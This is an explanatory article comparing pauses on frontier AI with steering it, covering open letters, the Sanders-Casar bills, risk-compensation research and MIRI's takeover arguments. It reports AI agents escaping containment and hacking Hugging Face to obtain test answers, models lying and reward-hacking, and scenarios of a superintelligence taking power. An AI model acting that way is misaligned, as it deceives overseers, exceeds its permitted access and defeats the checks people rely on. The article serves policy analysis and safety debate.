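# Does a moratorium on advanced AI give a false sense of control? Pausing development compared with steering it

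## What are a moratorium, a slowdown and steering?

A moratorium on artificial intelligence, or pause, halts a defined kind of AI development for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Calls for a halt reached a wide public in March 2023, when researchers and business leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Opponents have replied that a halt would give a false sense of control, meaning that people would believe it gave them more control than it did. Many of them prefer steering, which means shaping how people build and use AI while development continues. A slowdown, or pacing, is an intermediate option in which development continues more slowly.

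The word "pause" covers very different proposals. One would have stopped a single kind of training for six months. Another has no end date and could send people to prison for possessing a certain kind of system. What each would affect depends on which stage of a model's development it restricts.

### How companies make a frontier model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Numbers called parameters determine what it computes, and big models have hundreds of billions of them or more.

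To set those parameters, a company needs chips and data. The chips are specialized processors, often tens of thousands of them, joined by fast links so they can share one calculation. The data are mostly text and computer code from the internet, books and other collections, which engineers filter and clean. Before the large run, teams do a good deal of research, testing designs, data mixtures and training methods on small models and using the results to predict how a large one will perform.

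The training run repeats one simple step. The model predicts the next piece of text, and a program measures the error and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce it. After trillions of pieces of text, over weeks or months, the model has picked up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Developers then train it further by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for responses that human or automated raters prefer, and letting it practice on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. Much of the work on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, happens at this stage. The company then tests the model and may release it, usually as a service over the internet. Some companies also publish the parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can then run or alter these open-weight models.

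Engineers describe the size of a training run by its training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into it, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP). These are single steps of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the main run is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion pieces of text therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵ operations. A single processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years for that. Ten thousand of them would need 12 days at full speed, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A bill now before the U.S. Congress sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

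### Where a rule can take hold

Lawmakers, or AI companies themselves, can set rules on training runs, research, release or use. A rule on training runs bans or limits the large computations used to create a model. A rule on research covers the earlier experiments and ideas. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A rule on release sets conditions that a model must meet before the public can use it. A rule on use limits what a hospital, a bank or an army may do with a model it already has.

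Legislators can also restrict hardware. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This would limit the supply of computing power for every purpose, including training new models and running existing ones.

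Much of the debate depends on the difference between development and deployment. Development is the research and training that produce a model, and deployment is putting the model to use, inside a company or in public. A rule on deployment does not restrict development. If a law bars a company from selling a model until it passes a safety test, the company can still train the model and start on its successor. If the law covers only public release, the company can also use the untested model in its own research.

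That internal use already matters. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

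### Pacing, conditional commitments and steering

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Before the 2023 letter, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described something similar when it wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". A later statement, "Pacing the Frontier", takes its title from the same idea.

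Under a conditional commitment, a developer continues its work but promises to stop or delay if a stated danger sign appears. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made comparable promises in 2025. All three promises appear in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. An offer to stop if rivals stop depends instead on the rivals' conduct. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made such an offer in January 2026, according to the same office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

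The tools of steering include testing, audits, rules on release, liability and safety research. People who want a halt can also support these tools, and the best-known call for a halt includes a long list of them.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

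The proposed pause was narrow in scope. The signatories wrote that they did not want a pause on AI development in general, and the institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that products already on the market could stay in use. The scope was also loosely defined. The letter refers to systems "more powerful than GPT-4" and the FAQs to systems "larger than GPT-4", but a larger model is not always more powerful, since with better methods a developer can train a smaller model that outperforms it. Neither text gives a figure for training compute.

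Apart from the halt itself, the signatories proposed a program of steering. They called on laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make compliant systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". At the same time, developers were to work with policymakers on new regulatory authorities, the tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, certification, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

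The institute's site shows 31,810 signatures. The pause did not happen. No leading laboratory announced one, no government imposed one, and developers have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

The next prominent statement, on 30 May 2023, was a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Its signatories included Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hassabis and Altman, whose laboratories the March letter had addressed, thus endorsed the concern without committing to any change in what they trained.

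### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute returned to the subject on 22 October 2025 with a much shorter text. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures in an early newsletter, including those of eight Nobel laureates, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon. The count on its site later reached 134,015.

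The prohibition proposed in the 2023 letter applied to the next generation of models, which laboratories could start training at any moment, while the one in the 2025 statement applies to a kind of system that its signatories want nobody to build yet. The 2025 statement specifies no compute threshold, duration or procedure for deciding when a consensus exists.

In a comment that appears in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*, Russell wrote that the superintelligence statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took the signatories to mean roughly that, under present conditions, nobody should take a step with a substantial chance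 of directly bringing about superintelligence. On that reading, a person can sign without asking for any concrete short-term policy.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a concrete policy eleven months later, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. Sanders linked the bill to a recent incident in which, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. The bill has not become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

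The Sanders bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms human thinking in most fields or on most tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or loss of power. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, had set a lower threshold. It included any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

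The ban also extends to systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's ability to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one such trait, including inside a company.

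How much existing AI this would cover is debatable. Reason, a libertarian magazine critical of the bill, cites the sponsors' remark that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and concludes that the ban would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories are developing now. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of the pause, but it leaves open how many existing systems the list of traits would cover.

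The pause would apply to advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. From then on, Stan reports, no company could build or sell advanced AI without a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, so steering through licensing would replace the pause. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

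In November 2026, Casar floated a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has also introduced a bill against superintelligence, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law.

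| Proposal | What it stops | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | On broad scientific consensus about safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| Data center bill, March 2026 | Construction and upgrading of AI data centers | When Congress passes AI legislation that expressly ends it |
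| Sanders-Casar bill, ban | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor trait | Never |
| Sanders-Casar bill, pause | Development of systems at or above 10²⁵ operations | When the new department has its staff and its rules |

Only the 2023 letter specifies a length of time, and that is a minimum. If a pause ends when a condition is met, its length depends on whoever can meet that condition. For example, if Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill and then declined to fund the department, it would prolong the pause without voting to do so. Under the 2025 statement, nobody is responsible for declaring that the scientists agree.

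## What does the "false sense of control" objection claim?

Critics who say that a moratorium gives a false sense of control mean that a halt would leave much of the danger in place, that the public or its officials would feel protected anyway, and that they would therefore neglect something more useful.

The objection is hard to find in those words. The best-known critics of the 2023 letter did not use the phrase or write that a pause would create illusory security, though some of their arguments come close. The closest are in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, from AI Snake Oil, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They pointed out that pausing new models would do nothing about harm from models already in use. They also counted a pause among the "feel-good interventions" that distract from harder policy debates,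 such as whether to tax AI companies and spend the money on the arts.

A more recent commentator does touch on that feeling. In *The Pause Button Nobody Owns*, Freese (2026) writes that the idea of a pause button "sounds reassuring", but that if the AI companies hold the button, the people driving development also decide when it is going too fast. Freese wants somebody outside the race to have the authority to stop it. Freese is criticising a badly designed halt and would like a real one.

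### What the critics of 2023 wanted instead

The AI scientists Andrew Ng, of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, discussed the letter online on 7 April 2023. LeCun argued that governments should regulate products and leave research alone, as they already do for drugs, cars and aircraft. Developers would try a new system on a small scale, watch for actual harm, and fix or withdraw the system if they found any. He gave the example of early cars, which had poor brakes and no seat belts until people added protections one by one. On this view, stopping research would also stop the work that makes the technology safer.

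Ng wanted more safety research, transparency and auditing. In a letter to readers the following week, *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) called the pause unworkable unless governments intervened, and thought intervention would be even worse for competition and innovation. Ng also argued that the pause would do little good, because six months was a small part of a "decades-long journey" toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Ng added that fear of speculative risks draws attention from present ones such as bias and job losses.

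The point about six months assumes that advanced AI is a long way off, and that assumption now looks weak. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. LeCun's distinction between products and research is weak because a system can do damage before it becomes a product. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a safety exercise, which product rules do not normally cover.

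Brent Orrell, Chris Meserole and Adam Thierer, from three Washington think tanks, proposed something similar to LeCun's approach in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*. They argued that civil rights law, consumer protection, agencies' power to recall defective products and industry-specific rules already apply to algorithms. Courts can enforce those laws, and lawmakers can add new tools as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". Their example of the right approach was the voluntary risk framework that the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology had released that January.

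Societies have handled most technologies by fixing gaps as harms appear, and this has worked well where the early harms were visible and limited. People who fear a loss of control over AI doubt that the first serious failure would be limited. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about this question, which existing law cannot resolve.

The best-known line in favor of steering came two years later, when Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Amodei argued that the forces behind AI progress are too strong for anyone to stop, but that people can still choose the order in which they build things, what they use the technology for and how they introduce it. To steer it, Amodei proposed faster research into the inner workings of models, light transparency rules and export controls on chips. On 30 November 2026, Amodei,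 who by then supported pacing, still described a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The bus remark is about whether anyone can stop AI development. It supports the "false sense of control" objection only if people adopt a moratorium that doesn't work and then become less careful because they believe it does.

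### Three claims in one objection

The objection therefore breaks into three claims, each of which can be true or false on its own:

1. The halt leaves much of the risk running.
2. The public or officials believe that the halt has covered the risk.
3. Because they believe this, they neglect something that would have protected them better.

The objection fails in any of three cases. If the moratorium does contain the danger, people who feel safe are right. If it doesn't, but everybody knows that, nobody has a false sense of control. And if people are mistaken but would have done nothing else anyway, their mistake does little harm.

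The objection that a halt gives a false sense of control differs from the objection that it does too little. In ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve*, Mark Rodseth, a technology executive at the firm CI&T, compared a six-month pause to "throwing a brick into the Grand Canyon." A supporter of the halt can answer that complaint by asking for a longer or wider one. Correcting a false belief instead requires telling people plainly what the halt does not cover. If the problem is that other measures are being neglected, lawmakers can pass them at the same time.

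Several other objections also don't depend on the middle claim. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* describes a U.S. moratorium as easy to circumvent and not binding abroad, which supports the view that risk would continue but implies nothing about how safe people would feel. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, predicted that a pause would cause harm. Alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on weaker models, some research would move underground or to countries with laxer rules, and better chips would build up an overhang, meaning capability that developers could reach quickly once the pause ended. These harms could occur even if the public were fully informed.

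Distraction is easy to confuse with complacency. Sarah Myers West made the distraction argument in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and Several Other Technologists Call for a Pause*, saying that the letter's focus on hypothetical, long-term risks drew attention away from the regulation and enforcement needed now. Ng's point about speculative fears is similar. A distracted public worries too much about a distant danger, whereas complacency means worrying too little because someone seems to have dealt with the problem. Evidence that talk of a pause makes people more anxious would fit the distraction argument and count against the complacency argument.

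Even when all three claims hold, a halt can still do more good than harm, because the neglect has to outweigh whatever protection the halt does provide. A simple model shows how much neglect that takes. Suppose that a halt removes a share *h* of some risk, and that other measures at full strength remove a share *s* of what is left. False confidence then weakens those other measures by a fraction *k*. The halt leaves people worse off than no halt only if

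k > h(1 − s) / s(1 − h)

If, to use invented figures, the other measures would remove 30% of the risk, then 70% remains without a halt. A halt that removes 20% of the remaining risk leaves 56% of the original, as long as work on the other measures continues. For the halt to do net harm, complacency would have to weaken those measures by more than 58%. If the halt removes only 5% of the remaining risk, a weakening of about 12% is enough. The objection is therefore strongest against a halt that looks impressive but does little to reduce risk.

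### The same questions put to steering

Other policies can also give a false sense of control. Suppose a government requires a safety test before a company releases a model. The test may miss a dangerous ability or fail to cover the company's internal use of the model. Officials may still treat a pass as proof of safety and drop a stricter measure they would otherwise have taken, such as a halt to development.

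Some critics of steering make this argument. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* lists the 2023 U.S. executive order, the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley in Britain, and two industry safety initiatives, and concludes that none of them will make AGI safe. It relies on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for its premise that the problem of controlling such a system has no solution. That premise is very strong, but a reader can reject it and still wonder whether a long list of initiatives makes the danger look better managed than it is.

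More specifically, the AI Now Institute argues in its report *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI safety efforts led by industry technologists are weakening long-established safety protocols, such as those that govern nuclear systems. It says these efforts are also making it normal for armed forces to use untested and unreliable AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since extended their argument in a way that also applies to part of steering. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they criticize nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and organizations can obtain powerful AI. They call it brittle because one leak of a model's parameters can defeat it, and say it draws attention away from sturdier defenses nearer to the point of attack. Their examples include export controls, a ban on open-weight models and licenses to build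 powerful AI. They are not discussing a pause, and many advocates of steering want at least one of these measures. In the institute's 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they warn that if nonproliferation is the main defense, the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks".

### Would a halt make people feel safe?

No government has halted frontier training, so nobody has observed how the public behaves under a halt. The evidence on what people would believe is indirect, and much of it goes against the objection.

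Supporters of a pause do not seem to expect much reassurance from one. A former Google employee who signed the 2023 letter wrote in The Conversation's *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher* that a six-month moratorium "won't solve everything", and described slowing down as a way to steer. *We're Not Ready* favors a worldwide pause but is less certain that a partial one would be good. The objection, however, is mostly about people who, unlike these writers, haven't thought hard about the subject.

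*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reports that about 60% of the wider public supports the six-month pause. This is weak evidence for or against the objection, since a person can favor a measure without thinking it sufficient. A more useful survey would tell half its respondents that a halt was in force, then ask all of them how much they wanted audits, liability and safety research.

If the companies ran a halt themselves, people would distrust it from the start. According to Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, few people really trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, told TechRadar in September 2026 that he had leaned toward seeing the calls for a slowdown as "purely performative". The title of Gardels (2026), *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, contradicts the idea that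 a pause would make the public complacent. If a company stops work because the work is dangerous, the public learns that the company thinks it dangerous, which is not reassuring.

A government halt might reassure people more, because it would carry official authority. Brookings expects that a U.S. moratorium would rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and that violations would be almost impossible to detect without a whistleblower. If halts do create false confidence, one that officials could barely verify seems likely to do so.

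The record since 2023 counts mildly against the objection that a pause would lead to neglect of steering, because governments took up steering even after the call for a pause. Later that year 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* recounts. This shows that a demand for a halt can coexist with other measures, but not what an actual halt would do, since concern about the risks persists while the demand is unmet.

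Even some opponents of the pause saw little danger that a short one would lead to neglect of safety. On the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer quoted with approval a Bloomberg Opinion editorial that rejected the pause as bad for innovation. But its writers granted that if a brief, partial moratorium drew attention to safety, "it's hard to see much harm". They worried about roughly the opposite of complacency, that the moratorium would grow into a general opposition to progress.

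Narayanan and Kapoor describe a U.S. government that has done little to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, schools and power grids. This neglect has occurred without a moratorium, and they attribute it to veto points and slow procedure. So a critic who predicts neglect under a moratorium has to show that there would be more of it than there is now.

The design of a halt also matters. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), a defense of pauses by single companies, describes one in which the company moves its staff from capability research to alignment and product work. That would put more people on the neglected task of alignment, at least inside the company that paused.

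### Does partial protection make people careless?

Psychologists and economists have studied related questions for half a century, and their early results were more striking than the later ones.

The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" in a 1975 paper of that name to describe an expectation of personal success that is higher than the odds justify. In its best known study, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar each. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. When the experimenter later asked for their selling price, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer argued that choosing is normally part of exercising skill, so people who choose behave as if skill mattered even when the outcome is pure chance.

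Later researchers have questioned this result. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Giving people a choice rarely made them feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted, unless the choice actually improved their chances. In the exceptions, some participants already believed that the identical options differed. The paper concludes that choice does not seem to cause an illusion of control.

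Even taken at face value, Langer's finding would apply to only some of the people in the AI debate. The illusion affects the person who picks the ticket. The officials who impose a halt are in that position, and perhaps so are the campaigners who won it, but a citizen who reads about it in the news is not.

Research on risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when something makes an activity safer, comes closer to the question of neglect. The classic study is *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), by the economist Sam Peltzman. From the mid-1960s the U.S. government required carmakers to fit safety devices such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman used data from the years before regulation to estimate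 how death rates depended on factors such as income, speed and drinking. He then projected the rates forward and compared them with what happened. Total deaths were about as high as he had projected without regulation. Over time, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents. Peltzman inferred that drivers had offset the added safety by driving more dangerously.

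Cohen and Einav reached a different result with better data in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). Their data showed how many people wore seat belts in each U.S. jurisdiction and how that changed as states passed their laws. Seat belt use reduced total deaths, though by much less than the official estimate. They found no significant evidence that people who wore belts drove more carelessly.

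Reviews of other protective measures mostly agree with Cohen and Einav. *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (Esmaeilikia and colleagues, 2019) examined 23 studies of whether helmets go with riskier cycling. Eighteen did not support the idea, two supported it and three were mixed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some health officials worried that masks would make people careless about hygiene. *Is Risk Compensation Threatening Public Health in the Covid-19 Pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020) discusses six experiments covering more than 2,000 households. People assigned to wear masks did not report washing their hands less, and in two of the experiments they reported washing them more. People do compensate in some settings, but a complete offset like Peltzman's looks like the exception, so *k* in the model above is usually small.

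Peltzman's drivers correctly judge that their cars protect them better, and they give up some of that added safety by driving faster. Partial protection makes them less careful, but they don't hold the false belief that gives the objection its name.

### From individuals to governments

A driver chooses a speed many times a day and bears much of the risk. A government decides on AI policy slowly, through ministries, budgets and votes, while lobbyists and opposition parties point out what it has missed. Officials also don't sense directly how safe they are, as a driver does. These differences could make neglect either more or less likely, so results about seat belts and helmets apply only loosely to AI policy.

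In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein asked people whether they would support a carbon tax, which most economists consider an effective way to cut emissions. Some participants could also support a much weaker measure, enrolling households in green energy by default. Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, offering the weaker measure reduced support for the tax. The paper's explanation is that the measure gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. That explanation is close to the whole objection, and these experiments are the best experimental evidence for it.

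Two details limit what the experiments imply for a moratorium. First, a halt to frontier training would be neither cheap nor painless, unlike the default in the experiments. Second, support for the tax recovered when the researchers told participants how little the default would achieve and played down the cost of the tax, and participants liked the default no less. A legislature that fears complacency could likewise state in the law which risks the halt does not address.

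Officials can also neglect better measures without holding any false belief. Restrictions on AI companies are "morally satisfying", Narayanan and Kapoor observe, and a president can impose some of them alone, whereas strengthening hospitals and power grids takes legislation, money and many agencies working together. A government might therefore choose a halt because it is easier, knowing that it is not enough, and never take the other measures. The better evidence of how often that happens is historical, including what the nuclear powers did after the 1963 treaty banned their tests everywhere but underground. Psychological experiments are of little use for this question.

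## Why do some want development stopped and not only steered?

Societies usually make a technology safe by watching for harm and correcting it, and supporters of a halt can accept this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, grants that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies. It makes an exception for superintelligence because the first serious failure of such a system might leave nobody able to correct it. It adds that nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligence, and concludes that a limit has to apply before training starts and be set well below the level at which danger seems likely.

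### Harm that nobody could undo

Most harm from AI leaves survivors who can respond. If criminals use a model to shut down hospitals, engineers can repair the systems and lawmakers can tighten the rules. The MIRI researchers think humanity would probably survive even AI-assisted wars and biological attacks. They worry more about a system capable enough to take power from people permanently. Such a system might kill people deliberately to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

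In *The Problem*, another text from MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) explain why they expect this. They argue that AI will not stop improving at human level, and that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals. Those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, because engineers train a model until its behavior scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and cannot be sure how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. A system that pursued the wrong goals with superhuman ability would be lethal.

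The evidence for the step about wrong goals comes from current models. Users can still word requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Models also find unintended shortcuts to a high score, and sometimes lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. These failures show that current training does not make models reliably obedient. The claim that a far more capable model would seize power is a further inference, which those who make it judge "very likely".

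In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne offer another argument against relying on safety measures alone. If every advanced system eventually fails, and more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, then preventing early failures can make the eventual failure worse, because people keep building more powerful systems in the meantime. The argument assumes that failure is inevitable, so it doesn't hold if safety work can prevent failure altogether.

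### Why a rule on release may come too late

A company can use small trial runs to predict how accurately a large model will guess the next piece of text. But that accuracy is an average over a huge amount of text, so the company can't tell from it whether the model will be able to break into a bank's network.

AI can also go from below human ability to above it quickly. In the board game Go, according to Bensinger and colleagues, AI took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Regulators who had planned to step in once the programs matched professionals would have had a few months to act. Progress may be more gradual in work that lacks Go's fixed rules and clear winner, but nobody knows by how much.

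A rule that requires a safety test before release lets a company run the untested model on its own computers. If the model escapes, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, the damage happens while the company is collecting evidence for the regulator.

Another reason the MIRI researchers give for acting before training is that inspectors can look for the thousands of chips a large training run needs. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control how people run it, which takes more intrusive measures.

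Their proposed treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill and lower than the training compute of some models that companies had published by late 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. The researchers chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

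Even a wide margin shrinks, because training compute is only a stand-in for ability. The treaty's proponents estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a tenfold margin disappears in about two years, so the treaty would also restrict research.

This reasoning supports control before training, which a licensing system could provide without a halt. A government might allow a large training run if the company first showed that the resulting model would be safe. The case for a halt also depends on the claim that no company can show this today. If that is true, a strict licensing system would have the same effect as a ban, because no company could get a license.

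### The case for stopping now

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (summary of *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). In an earlier article, *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), Miotti wrote that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more competent than any person, and that many experts expected such AI within five years. Waiting for a warning means relying on luck, because the accident must be bad enough to persuade governments, mild enough to survive, and early enough for them to act.

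Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks the time to pause is now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving expects several basic disputes about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course, so people have to act without the answers. Because of these disputes, Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming the figure is precise. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Irving allowed that the companies' safety plans might work. But nobody has a strong argument that they will, and Irving expects conditions to change sharply as models pass human intelligence.

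That is a good reason not to wait for agreement, but a weaker reason to believe the 50% estimate. The estimate can fairly reflect one expert's uncertainty, but a reader who starts from different assumptions can look at the same open disputes and arrive at 5%.

In an open letter in August 2026, Bernie Sanders appealed to AI companies' own promises and asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause. He wrote that OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" if capabilities reached a "critical" threshold, until it had strong safeguards, and declared that capabilities had reached that threshold. His bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to his office. Axios noted that OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day he announced the bill.

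OpenAI itself judges whether it has reached its threshold, an arrangement of the kind Freese objected to. But Sanders's evidence was loose. He quoted the head of the CIA, who had called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", and that comparison does not show whether a model has reached OpenAI's threshold.

Some people who accept all of this would still rather pause later. They argue that a pause can last only a limited time, so it should come when the models are most useful for safety research. The forum post *AI pause the case for ASAP* replies that nobody can stop development at the exact moment it becomes necessary. An early pause would set up the mechanisms for a later one and show the public that a pause is possible.

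Readers of the post disagreed about that last effect. One saw about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one less likely, because a pause that let China catch up or didn't visibly reduce risk could discredit the idea. Another pointed to the U.S. government's recent controls on Anthropic's model Fable as a sign that officials can act fast when they want to. Those controls restricted access to a finished model, but an agreement with China to stop training would take much longer.

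### The power to stop as part of steering

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he names three "security factors" on which the safe development of advanced AI depends:

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves.
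- **Capability restraint** is the ability to steer and restrain development when safety requires it.

Suppose a company's evaluators find that its next model could evade monitoring, and its researchers do not yet know how to prevent that. The company must then be able to hold the model back until they do, or the evaluators' warning will have no effect. It also needs evaluations to know when to stop, and progress on safety to start again safely.

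On this account, the power to stop is part of steering, so the usual contrast between them is partly mistaken. An audit or a safety test protects people only if a bad result can lead to a delay. Amodei's bus needs brakes as well as a steering wheel, and Carlsmith calls this work "building the brakes". Carlsmith doubts that a single long pause is the right model, and would prefer restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with standards that a developer can meet.

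People still disagree about when to slow or stop development. Carlsmith puts most weight on having the option to do so, in case stronger evidence shows that it is necessary, though he thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would probably be restraining AI a good deal already. Some opponents admit that survival might depend on a slowdown and reject one anyway. Carlsmith writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the cases where survival does depend on it.

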